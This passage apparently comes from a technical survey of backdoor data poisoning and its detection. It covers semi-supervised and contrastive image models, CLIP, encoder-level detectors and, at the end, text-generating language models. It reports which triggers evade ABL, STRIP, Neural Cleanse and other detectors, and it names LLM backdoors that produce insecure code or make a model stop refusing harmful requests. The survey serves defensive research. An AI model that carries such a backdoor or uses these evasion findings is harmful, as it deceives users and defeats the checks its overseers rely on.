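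Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, followed 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images through FixMatch training. Throughout training, they counted how many images the model confidently labeled as the target class, how many it confidently labeled as another class, and how many fell below the confidence threshold. The number labeled as the target class grew steadily until nearly all the poisoned images suddenly switched to it, including some that the model had confidently labeled as another class. The attack success rate stayed low for many steps and then jumped, whereas with supervised training it climbed gradually from early on.

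Pseudo-labels make some attacks fail. A stop sign with a sticker usually gets the pseudo-label "stop", so dirty-label poisoning of unlabelled images doesn't work. Connor and Emanuele also found that the attack failed when they distorted the poisoned images so much that the model assigned them to many different classes. The trigger then appeared with too many labels to help the model predict any of them. But with moderate distortion, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time on average, compared with 82.6% when the same kind of images came with fixed labels.

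Shejwalkar and colleagues isolated the effect of the heavy distortion by adding it to ordinary supervised training. It cut the success rate of a clean-label attack with a small patch from 83.4% to zero, because the distorted copies often no longer contained the patch. The success rate of an attack with a faint pattern over the whole image fell only from 99.8% to 88.9%. That is close to the attack's 88.1% under FixMatch, so the distortion may account for most of the difference between the two ways of training.

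Narcissus, the hardest attack to detect in Pan and colleagues' supervised tests, almost never succeeded with FixMatch, however, even though it succeeded 99.5% of the time in supervised training with heavy distortion. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the trigger's sensitivity to small changes kept the poisoned images from getting the target class as their pseudo-label.

All this assumes that the labelled images are clean. Pal, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023), started instead with a CIFAR-10 model that already had a backdoor from poisoned labelled data. When it labelled clean images and trained on them, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.81%. When 10% of the unlabelled images carried the trigger, it stayed at 100%. The model had presumably given those images the target label itself, and so taught itself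 the backdoor again. (*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) uses semi-supervised training to defend against poisoned labelled data, which is a separate problem.)

### How much testing there has been

There is little evidence on how well detectors work when the unlabelled data is poisoned. In the main tests, Shejwalkar and colleagues tried two detection methods, ABL and STRIP, on four combinations of dataset and training algorithm. Detectors have been tested more widely on supervised classifiers. Pan and colleagues compared seven detectors on seven attacks, and Yu and colleagues used 1,582 models. They and others have also tested detectors on contrastive models.

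Most of what follows about clustering and trigger inversion is therefore inference from how the methods work.

### Early loss: tested

ABL looks for examples whose loss falls unusually early. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that it had no useful effect. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 88.1% without ABL and 89.3% with it. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, it was 97.1% in both cases. The average loss was almost the same on poisoned and clean unlabelled images. They attribute this to the heavy distortion, which stops the poisoned images from becoming easy to learn.

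The threshold also gives every image without a confident pseudo-label a loss of exactly zero, so a filter that collects the lowest losses would begin with the images with the least confident predictions. A defender could ignore the threshold and compute the loss for every pseudo-label. But a low loss would then mean only that the model predicts the same class for both copies of an image, which is also true of easy clean images.

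The type of trigger might partly explain ABL's failure, since ABL had also missed every Narcissus image in supervised training. Shejwalkar and colleagues' table of defences covers only semi-supervised models, so it can't separate the trigger's effect from that of the pseudo-labels. The number of poisoned images doesn't explain the failure, because ABL sets aside 500 CIFAR-10 images, five times as many as were poisoned, and in supervised training it had found 18 of 25 BadNets images.

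Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested ABL again in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, using two triggers on four datasets, and the attack success rate never fell below 88%. This is only partly a replication, because they reused some of the earlier results. For one trigger, their SVHN figures are identical to those from 2022.

### Clustering by class: inferred

Spectral signatures and activation clustering compare examples that share a label. Connor and Emanuele point out that unlabelled data have no labels to group by, but they didn't test either method. A defender could group the images by their final pseudo-labels after training. If the model has gone through the sudden switch that Connor and Emanuele saw, nearly all the poisoned images will be in one group.

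The poisoned images may still be hard to find. Wang and colleagues note that a poisoning rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10 amounts to 2% of the target class. At that share, Tran and colleagues' proof applies only if the average poisoned image lies about 17 standard deviations from the average clean one. The requirement would be the same if these images came with fixed labels.

Unlike fixed, correct labels, pseudo-labels can be wrong, which can make poisoned images harder to detect. Shejwalkar and colleagues' FixMatch model classified 93.5% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If it did equally well on the unlabelled training images, a typical group of 5,000 images with the same pseudo-label would contain about 325 from other classes and 100 poisoned ones. A detector that looks for the direction of greatest variation, or for the smaller of two clusters, might then flag deer that the model mistook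 for horses. The poisoned images could look more normal than the deer because they really are horses.

Clustering during training would probably work even worse, because the poisoned images may still be spread across several classes. AGPD has the same problem, since it also needs a label for every example.

Wang and colleagues state more firmly that the signals that activation clustering, ABL and MM-BD rely on disappear in semi-supervised models, but their comparison of defences includes only ABL of these three methods.

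### Entropy on blended images: tested

STRIP can run on a FixMatch model without changes, because the model outputs a probability for each class and STRIP uses no training labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that STRIP caught more than 90% of triggered inputs for FixMatch on SVHN. It failed completely for FixMatch on CIFAR-10, and also for the related algorithms ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10 and MixMatch on SVHN.

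The reported explanation is that STRIP works only if the model has learned the backdoor very thoroughly. The attack success rate was 97.1% for the model where STRIP worked and between 83.7% and 88.1% for the others. This fits STRIP's assumption that the trigger still works when an input containing it is blended with other inputs, though four models are little evidence.

STRIP may also fail on models trained with MixMatch or ReMixMatch for a more direct reason. Both methods use mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images and matching blends of their labels. If the model has learned to divide its probability evenly between the two classes in an even blend, the entropy of its prediction is 1 bit, even if one image carries the trigger. The threshold for the CIFAR-10 model in Gao and colleagues' tests was 0.28 bits, so STRIP would pass such an input. FixMatch doesn't use mixup, so mixup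 can't explain the failure on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch.

### Searching the finished classifier: inferred

Trigger inversion doesn't use the training data, so it searches for a trigger the same way wherever the labels came from. Connor and Emanuele expect methods that examine a trained network to work about as well after semi-supervised training as after supervised training, but they don't report testing this.

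The trigger is more likely to be the problem. Heavy distortion eliminates many small patches, so the backdoors that survive tend to have triggers that cover the image or appear in several places. Neural Cleanse missed large triggers on traffic signs even after supervised training. But a trigger that survives distortion has to work when part of it is missing, so the search might find a small piece that is enough to activate the backdoor. It would take an experiment to determine which effect is stronger.

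MM-BD also has the outputs it needs, but pseudo-labels could cause more false alarms. It can mistake a class that the model favours for a backdoor target, and a model that labels its own data may favour some classes. In shorter FixMatch runs by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the model recognised as few as 65% of clean images from the target class for one choice of target. Mislabelled images enlarge the class they are put in, and training on them can reinforce the imbalance.

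### Watching the labels change

Pseudo-labels also offer a signal that supervised training doesn't have. Because many poisoned images switch to the target class at about the same time, Connor and Emanuele suggest removing images whose pseudo-labels change rapidly. They didn't build or test such a filter.

The filter would need to distinguish these changes from ordinary learning, since clean images also change labels as the model improves. Many images suddenly moving into one class would be more suspicious than a single change. But the filter would miss a poisoned image that had the target label from the start, and Connor and Emanuele found that most images with little or no distortion had that label from the start. Removing only the images that switch might still weaken the backdoor, because the images the model has trouble classifying at first seem to be the ones that make it rely on the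 trigger.

### Repairing the model or altering the data

Most defences in this area don't try to identify poisoned images. Some repair the trained model using clean labelled data. Fine-tuning trains the model further on those data. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that clean images don't activate, then fine-tunes the model. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes one copy of the model, then trains the original to match that copy's internal activations.

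Three teams tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch: Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022); Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*; and Wang and colleagues (2025). The table gives the attack success rate in percent after each defence.

| Defence | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 3.6 | 86.5 |
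| Fine-pruning | 82.6 | 95.0 | 80.6 |
| NAD | 64.0 | 3.3 | 59.8 |
| ABL | 89.3 | not tested | 92.6 |

The results for fine-tuning and NAD contradict each other, and the amount of clean data may not explain why. Lee and colleagues gave the repair methods additional clean data, whereas the 2022 models had only 100 labelled images. But Wang and colleagues had 4,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning still left an attack success rate of 86.5%. The fine-tuning settings may matter more than the number of images, but none of the three teams tested this.

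Lee and colleagues propose UPure, a method that alters every unlabelled image before training. It converts each image into frequencies, changes the high frequencies, which hold fine detail, and converts the result back into an image. They tried setting the high frequencies to zero, replacing them with those of another image, and adding random noise to them. Adding noise gave the best balance of accuracy and protection.

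To decide how much of the image to alter, they use the rate-distortion-perception trade-off, a result from the theory of data compression:

$$R(D,P)=\min_{p(\hat X\mid X)} I(X;\hat X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D,\quad d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\le P$$

$X$ is the original image and $\hat X$ the altered one. The rate, $I(X;\hat X)$, measures how much information about the original remains. $D$ limits the average difference between an image and its altered version, and $P$ limits how far the altered images as a group may differ from natural ones. A lower rate leaves less room for a trigger, while the two limits keep the images useful for training. The formula gives the smallest possible rate but, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't provide a practical design for reaching it. The evidence for UPure therefore comes mainly from experiments.

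With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, UPure reduced the attack success rate from 97.54% to zero and accuracy on clean images from 92.80% to 91.05%. UPure was less effective with ReMixMatch, leaving an attack success rate of 29.62%. On CIFAR-100, ReMixMatch's accuracy fell from 72.60% to 61.82%. The tests covered only triggers with a repeating pattern, the kind UPure targets.

Wang and colleagues blur the images and, early in training, teach the model which classes an image does not belong to. Later, they blend unlabelled images with labelled ones, so that the trigger appears alongside many classes. Across several attacks, these three measures together reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) published a journal version.

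Wang and colleagues found that blurring alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 percentage points, but Lee and colleagues measured a loss of 28 points, perhaps because they used a stronger blur. The full combination also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, from 71.1% to 65.4% for one of the triggers. When the attacker poisoned every unlabelled image of the target class, 21.3% of triggered inputs still produced the backdoor target.

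A defender who uses either method has to accept the loss of accuracy without learning whether the data was poisoned. Wang and colleagues also assume that the labelled images are clean. They tried adding ABL and fine-pruning for cases where those images are poisoned too, but found there were too few labels for either to work well.

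## What changes when a model learns by comparing examples?

Training on pseudo-labels still produces a classifier, whereas contrastive training produces an encoder and gives no example a class as its target. This changes what a low loss means and how a trigger gets into the model.

### What a low loss means without labels

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, trained SimCLR on batches of 512 images with a temperature of 0.5. Each view then has one correct match and 1,022 wrong ones. Suppose the encoder does very well on one image, so that its two views have a similarity of 1 with each other and 0 with everything else. The loss is still

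$$-\log\frac{e^{1/0.5}}{e^{1/0.5}+1022}\approx 4.94$$

The loss therefore never gets close to ABL's usual threshold of 0.5, so Li and colleagues had to set a new one relative to how far the loss falls during training.

The loss on an image also depends on the rest of its batch. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a poisoned image shares its batch with about five others. If the encoder relies so heavily on the trigger that the ten views of those other images also have a similarity of 1 with the image, its loss rises to about 5.00. The trigger makes it easier to match the two views of a poisoned image but harder to tell that image from other poisoned ones. Cross-entropy on a label doesn't penalize this similarity, because it rewards a model for treating all the poisoned images alike.

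The attacker can't label a poisoned picture "plane" either, so attacks on image-only contrastive learning usually put the trigger on real pictures of planes. The plane's features keep these pictures near clean pictures of planes in feature space, while the trigger links them to one another. When the trigger later appears on a picture of a dog, the encoder places that picture in the same region, and a classifier trained on top of the encoder classifies it as a plane.

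The attack works only if the encoder still represents the poisoned pictures like other pictures of planes. Li and colleagues varied the size of a patch on 32 × 32 images and trained encoders with MoCo, a contrastive method that compares each image with a long queue of earlier ones. The attack success rate was 9.7% with a patch one pixel wide, 64.3% at 10 pixels, and 0.8% at 20 pixels, where the patch covers 39% of the image. In supervised training, the success rate rose quickly with patch size and stayed near 100%. A contrastive model has to learn both the plane and the trigger from the same pictures, while a supervised model can learn the trigger alone.

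### The same triggers under both kinds of training

For their main comparison, Li and colleagues used two triggers. One was a 5 × 5 patch in a random position, and the other was a spectral trigger that strengthened certain frequencies across the whole image. They put each trigger on 1% of the training images, all from the target class, so the supervised versions were clean-label attacks. They trained the classifiers for 20 epochs and the encoders for 500 so that both reached similar accuracy.

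On CIFAR-10, the spectral backdoor succeeded 98.3% of the time with SimCLR, while neither clean-label backdoor succeeded more than 66.7% of the time in the supervised classifiers. A weak backdoor therefore can't explain why detectors missed the spectral trigger in SimCLR.

The supervised loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, while the contrastive loss fell at about the same pace on both across three contrastive methods and three datasets. One of these methods, BYOL, trains only on matching views and never uses other images as wrong answers, so the makeup of the batch can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues argue that the model learns the trigger and the ordinary content of the poisoned images together, so these images are no longer easier to learn than clean ones.

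This removes most of what ABL measures. When ABL set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, it found 92.8% of the spectral poisons in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training. When it set aside 5%, it still found 39.6% of the contrastive poisons, about eight times as many as a random 5% would contain. The poisoned images tended to have a low loss, but many clean images had a lower one, and only about 200 of the 2,500 images set aside were poisoned.

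A further experiment links the change to the loss function. Li and colleagues took a backdoored SimCLR encoder, added a classifier and fine-tuned both on a small labelled dataset that included 50 poisoned images. The signal returned as soon as the model trained on labels, with the loss falling much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones.

### Entanglement

In a supervised classifier, poisoned and clean images with the same label often form separate clusters. To test whether this also happens in an encoder, Li and colleagues took clean images from the target class and looked at their nearest neighbours in feature space. The neighbours came from a pool with equal numbers of images from every class, plus the same number of poisoned images, which counted as a class of their own. The entanglement ratio for class $c$ is the average share of neighbours that belong to it:

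$$\mathrm{ER}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'\in N_k(x)}\mathbf{1}[x'\text{ belongs to }c]\right]$$

Here $x$ is a clean image from the target class and $N_k(x)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, roughly as many as came from the target class. In supervised classifiers, poisoned images carried the target label but were no more common among the neighbours than images from an unrelated class.

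The overlap develops throughout the network. Li and colleagues cut a SimCLR encoder off at different depths and trained a classifier on what was left. From the shallowest cut to the deepest, accuracy on clean images rose from 64.5% to 83.1%, and the attack success rate rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. No layer in this test captured the trigger well but ordinary objects poorly, so a defender can't easily avoid the overlap by looking at an earlier layer.

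Li and colleagues gave activation clustering and SCAn the true class labels, which would not be available for an unlabelled dataset. Activation clustering still failed to identify the target class, whose silhouette score was lower than those of some clean classes. The table compares the other detectors on CIFAR-10, using SimCLR for the contrastive results.

| Detector and measure | Spectral, supervised | Spectral, contrastive | Patch, supervised | Patch, contrastive |
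|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL: % of poisons found when setting aside 1% of images | 92.8 | 2.4 | 93.6 | 0.8 |
| SCAn: % found at a 1% false positive rate | 66.5 | 28.0 | 71.8 | 63.3 |
| STRIP: % found at a 1% false positive rate | not reported | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index (above 2 is suspicious) | 1.47 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.09 |

ABL gives the clearest evidence that the training method matters, since it worked on both supervised backdoors but neither contrastive one. SCAn lost more than half its detection rate on the spectral trigger but less than nine percentage points on the patch. Entanglement therefore doesn't hide every trigger equally well from a detector that accounts for normal variation.

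STRIP found almost none of the contrastive poisons, but it also found only 2.4% of the supervised patch poisons. When Li and colleagues used a dirty-label version of the supervised patch attack, STRIP found 30.6%. Much of its failure may therefore come from clean-label poisoning rather than from the contrastive loss. Clean-label poisoning leaves the model relying partly on the image's ordinary content.

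The contrastive results come from running Neural Cleanse on a classifier trained with clean labels on top of the encoder. For the patch trigger, the anomaly index fell from 4.57 in the supervised classifier, well above the threshold, to 1.09. For the spectral trigger, it fell from 1.47 to 0.72, but Neural Cleanse had already missed that backdoor in the supervised classifier. Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger, and a spectral trigger covers the whole image.

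### Detection on unlabelled data

Pan and colleagues gave the detectors no labels for the poisoned dataset. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of trigger and adapted existing detectors to use the resulting encoder. Confusion training, the best of the older methods on supervised classifiers, couldn't be used because it needs labels. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images each detector found.

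| Detector | Checkerboard patch (5% poisoned) | Coloured square (5%) | Spectral trigger (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| ABL | 5.8 | 6.2 | 20.2 | 10.7 |
| Activation clustering | 6.7 | 9.9 | 36.8 | 17.8 |
| Beatrix | 0.9 | 2.8 | 73.4 | 25.7 |
| ASSET | 91.5 | 96.0 | 97.4 | 95.0 |

(The original results list the first two poisoning rates as 0.5% in one place and 5% in another, but the detection and false positive rates only fit 5%.)

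No existing method averaged above 26%, but the average understates how useful Beatrix was, because it includes the checkerboard and the coloured square, which had attack success rates below 10%. When an encoder hardly responds to a trigger, a detector has little to measure, and missing the backdoor also does less harm. Beatrix found nearly three quarters of the images with the spectral trigger, the only effective one. After Pan and colleagues removed the images it flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell from 81.4% to 16.8%.

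Activation clustering's 36.8% detection rate overstates its performance, because it also flagged 21.3% of the clean images. On the checkerboard, it flagged a larger share of clean images than of poisoned ones. ABL flagged about 1.5% of the dataset in the spectral test and found 20.2% of the poisons. Li and colleagues found 2.4% when ABL set aside 1% of the dataset and 39.6% when it set aside 5%, so the two studies' results are broadly consistent on how much of the loss signal remains.

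The team that built ASSET reported its high scores. ASSET trains a separate model to respond differently to poisoned and clean examples, rather than relying on a trace that ordinary training happens to leave. It also found more than 90% of the poisoned images in tests with MoCo, BYOL and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image.

### Captions act as labels

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) trains an image encoder and a text encoder to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. Its loss has the same form as SimCLR's, except that it matches each image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and each caption to its own image.

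Captions let an attacker mislabel images, which image-only training prevents. The attacker can add a trigger to a picture of a dog and caption it "a photo of a banana". The picture then no longer has to look like a banana to end up near bananas in feature space. Captions therefore restore the distinction between dirty-label and clean-label poisoning.

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on 2.3 million captioned web images. Poisoning about 230 of these images (0.01%) with a patch trigger gave an attack success rate of 100% on a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

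They tried ABL and several general-purpose outlier detectors that have no connection with backdoors. The simplest of these, k-distance, measures how far an example is from its $k$th nearest neighbour in feature space. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

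Here $q$ is the example under test, $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, and $d_k$ is the distance to the $k$th nearest neighbour. If $d_k$ is 0.9 for an example and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, its score is 1.5. An example in an evenly filled region scores about 1. The calculation needs no labels. It is fast because Huang and colleagues compare each image only with a random batch, and it took about 15 minutes for the whole dataset, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL.

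They also tested Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of an image that keeps the model's output the same. The table gives AUC in percent for three of the ten attacks. ViT is a vision transformer, an image encoder with a different architecture from ResNet-50.

| Attack | Encoder | ABL | Cognitive Distillation | k-distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ResNet-50 | 27.9 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
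| Faint overlay | ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Clean-label patch | ResNet-50 | 63.5 | 48.7 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Patch | ViT | 29.2 | 8.4 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| Faint overlay | ViT | 65.4 | 96.4 | 99.7 | 88.4 |
| Clean-label patch | ViT | 57.8 | 50.3 | 69.2 | 71.5 |

ABL's score of 27.9% is well below chance. In about 72% of comparisons, the poisoned image had a higher loss than the clean one, the opposite of what ABL assumes. Huang and colleagues point out that random batches make the loss noisy, but noise alone would give a score near 50%. The mismatch between picture and caption might keep the loss high until the model has learned the trigger. That can't fully explain the score, because the other dirty-label attacks with a single trigger gave ABL scores of 56% to 62% with the same encoder.

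Cognitive Distillation shows even more clearly that a signal can change direction. In supervised classifiers, the trigger, a small part of a poisoned image, is enough to preserve the model's output, so a small mask is suspicious. In CLIP, Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images had larger masks than clean ones, so they reversed the rule. The reversed rule scored 97.2% for the patch trigger with ResNet-50 but 8.4% with ViT, where the original rule would have scored 91.6%, so a defender can't use the signal without knowing which rule applies.

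SLOF scored above 99% on eight of the ten attacks with ResNet-50. It was weaker with ViT, and weakest on the clean-label patch. That backdoor succeeded only 19% of the time with ViT, which may partly explain why it was hard to detect. But clean-label poisoning also lowered SLOF's score to about 89–90% on two other web datasets, where the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with ResNet-50. When the caption accurately describes the picture, the poisoned image has real similarities to clean ones and can end up among them, much as in image-only training.

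To catch 95% of the patch poisons with ResNet-50, SLOF would still flag 0.25% of the clean images, or about 5,700 clean images for some 220 poisoned ones. This matters less than it might, since web data contains so many useless pairs. Huang and colleagues removed the most unusual 10% of the dataset and trained a new model. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. (The same scores also led them to an accidental backdoor in the original data.)

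The CLIP results show that poisoned images can be very easy to find in a contrastive model if the detector measures something suited to that model. A recent review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), repeats the view that supervised defences often fail in contrastive settings because of entanglement, but the CLIP results limit how far that view extends.

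### Why poisons form a cluster in one study and outliers in another

Li and colleagues also found a way to detect contrastive poisons. It relies on their observation that, in a SimCLR encoder, images with the trigger lay much closer to one another than clean images of any class did. This clustering is compatible with entanglement, despite appearing to be its opposite, because a tight group can lie inside the region that the target class occupies.

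They therefore used DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, and removed the densest groups. At a poisoning rate of 1%, one setting found 96.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack succeeded 13.3% of the time. A stricter setting flagged only 0.4% of the clean images but missed about 100 poisoned ones, and the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time. A slower algorithm, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poisoned images and flagged no clean ones.

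So one method removes images with unusually close neighbours, and the other removes images with unusually distant ones. Much of the difference comes from how many poisoned images the detector can see at once. In a random batch of 1,024 images with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the probability that a poisoned image is the only one is

$$0.9999^{1023}\approx 0.90$$

If a poisoned image is the only one in the sample, its nearest neighbours are all clean and far away. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it has about ten other poisoned images close to it. The poisoned images could therefore look like outliers in the first case and a cluster in the second, even if their arrangement is the same in both.

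The number of poisoned images in a batch doesn't fully explain the detectors' results, though. Huang and colleagues used $k=16$ and ran the detectors on batches of 2,048. At a poisoning rate of 5%, such a batch contains about 100 poisoned images, more than enough to fill all 16 places among a poisoned image's nearest neighbours. SLOF still had an AUC of 99.9%. Relative to the clean images around them, the poisoned images must have been more spread out than in the SimCLR encoder. This may be because they showed many kinds of objects, while the poisoned images in SimCLR all came from one class.

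At a poisoning rate of 10%, the other poisoned images in a batch lowered SLOF's AUC to 63.0%. Raising $k$ to 256 brought it back to 99.99%, because a batch contains only about 200 poisoned images, so the 256th nearest neighbour has to be clean.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, another outlier measure, describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. For the same model and patch trigger, its AUC fell from 99.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.01% to 0.3% at 1%, where it almost always ranked clean examples as more suspicious than poisoned ones. A defender rarely knows the poisoning rate in advance, which favours SLOF with a large $k$ over a measure that works only at the low end of the range.

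### DECREE

The methods so far examine training images, but someone who downloads a finished encoder needs to check the model itself. One option is to train a classifier on top of the encoder and run Neural Cleanse on the result. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an encoder whose backdoor target was a picture of the digit one. The anomaly index was 2.18 for a classifier of house numbers, just above the threshold. It was 1.23 for a classifier of everyday objects and 1.49 for one of traffic signs, neither of which has a class for the digit one. To detect the backdoor this way, a defender would have to guess which task the attacker had in mind.

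DECREE, Feng and colleagues' own method, does not need to guess the target, because a backdoored encoder maps all triggered images to nearly the same embedding whatever the target is. They measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. Adding the trigger raised it from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

DECREE uses a mask $m$ and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but it looks for the smallest mask that makes the images resemble one another:

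$$\min \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(h(x'_p),h(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

Here $h$ is the encoder, and $x'_p$ and $x'_q$ are two images with the candidate trigger added. One search covers every possible target, so it takes only 15 to 20 seconds on a small encoder.

A single search gives only one mask, so DECREE has no clean classes to compare it with. It therefore uses a fixed threshold, and flags an encoder if the mask's size is less than 10% of the largest value an input could have. Whether 10% is the right figure depends on the architectures and training data a defender encounters.

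DECREE caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders with a text target. Feng and colleagues explain that several captions can describe the same target, so the triggered images cluster less tightly. The backdoors in these tests were strong, since encoders with an image target were included only if the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues also report that DECREE may fail on triggers that cover the whole image and on stealthier attacks.

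### Later tests of encoder detectors

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) ran DECREE on CLIP models with several kinds of backdoor, including overlays and warping. DECREE found masks about ten times smaller for these models than for the clean CLIP model, so triggers that cover the whole image don't always defeat it. However, the paper tested only one clean model and gives no false positive rate.

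In 2026, *DEFUSE* compared detectors on seven attacks using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and would be about 0.5 for random guessing on equal numbers of triggered and clean images. DECREE scored 0.95 on a CLIP backdoor, but 0.49 and 0.72 on two attacks that poisoned image-only contrastive training. These scores don't overturn DECREE's own results, because they are for individual images and DECREE was built to judge whole encoders.

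In the same comparison, the outlier method of Huang and colleagues scored 0.96 on the CLIP backdoor but only 0.52 and 0.51 on the two image-only attacks. One of those attacks, BLTO, uses an image generator to make its triggers, and SLOF had detected a BLTO backdoor in CLIP with an AUC of 99.9%. This suggests that the kind of contrastive training matters as well as the trigger. *DEFUSE* concludes that the local density pattern found in CLIP doesn't hold for encoders trained on images alone.

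Its own detector is designed to avoid such patterns. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained to turn an encoder's representation back into a picture. A clean picture of a dog should come back as some kind of dog. If the picture contains a trigger, its representation lies near the backdoor target, so it may come back as a banana. A second encoder, which the defender has to trust, then measures whether the original and generated pictures show similar things. The method scored at least 0.81 on all seven attacks.

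In a harder test, only 1% of the images were poisoned and each detector could remove at most 10% of the data. Both this method and the outlier method removed the CLIP backdoor, but almost every defence failed on the other attacks. Clean-label poisoning may be part of the reason. If a training image shows a lorikeet and the backdoor target is also "lorikeet", a reconstruction that shows a lorikeet matches the image and doesn't reveal the poisoning. The mismatch appears only when the attacker later adds the trigger to an image of something else.

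*BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that one earlier encoder detector, which reconstructs images with a decoder, depends on auxiliary data similar to the encoder's training data. Its own method uses only the suspect encoder and the input being tested.

A system can also have a backdoor when its encoder is clean. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) considers CLIP classifiers that a developer has adapted by tuning the text prompts for each class. An attacker can put a backdoor in those prompts, changing the text vectors while leaving the image vectors almost unchanged. A detector that looks for unusual image features would find little. But the prompts give the defender a fixed list of classes again, so *CLIP-Inspector* can search for a trigger for each class, as Neural Cleanse does.

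## Why are backdoors in text-generating models harder to detect?

An autoregressive model outputs a posterior over one token at a time, but the backdoor target is usually a whole reply or a way of replying. This makes the target much harder to search for and the posterior harder to interpret.

### Too many targets to try

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each possible target, so it needs ten searches for a ten-class classifier. For a text-generating model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need about $10^{47}$ searches to cover every possible ten-token target.

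*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token sentence that praises a political candidate. Meta's open model LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $3\times10^{31}$ sequences of that length.

Even a defender who knew the target would struggle to recover the trigger. The search would have to find a trigger $b$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{m}-\log p_\theta(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\,x_i\oplus b)$$

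Here $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the target's tokens, and $x_i\oplus b$ is a clean prompt with the trigger added. As with text classifiers, tokens can't change gradually, and the same trigger has to work on every prompt. The trigger also has to produce all the target's tokens in the right order, and one wrong token early can change the rest of the reply.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together. They first look for a trigger that makes the replies to different prompts start with the same token. They take that token as the start of the target, then search for the next token while trying to keep the first. On a model with a known backdoor, four search algorithms, including DBS, still had a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. In tests on many models, five searches of this kind had an average AUC of about 61%, not much better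 than chance.

Some targets have no fixed wording. For example, a backdoor can make a model write insecure code, switch to German or stop refusing harmful requests. The model's output then depends on the prompt, so there is no single string $a$ to search for.

### Ordinary text is often predictable

STRIP treats low entropy as a warning sign. A text-generating model has an entropy for each token it writes, computed over its vocabulary instead of a list of classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the entropy can be as high as 15.6 bits, but it is often close to zero in normal text. After "once upon a", almost all the probability goes to "time". The same happens in legal boilerplate, famous quotations and any other passage the model has memorised. Low entropy on a few tokens is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

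A backdoor doesn't always lower the entropy of a model's output. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments was random, so a model that had learned to write it should be unusually uncertain about each token. A model whose backdoor makes it switch to German may be about as uncertain as any other model writing German.

### ConfGuard

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, look for a long run of confident tokens instead of a few isolated ones. As the model writes a reply, their detector counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 99%. It resets the count at the first token that falls short and stops the reply if the count reaches ten. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a probability above 99% means an entropy below about 0.24 bits.

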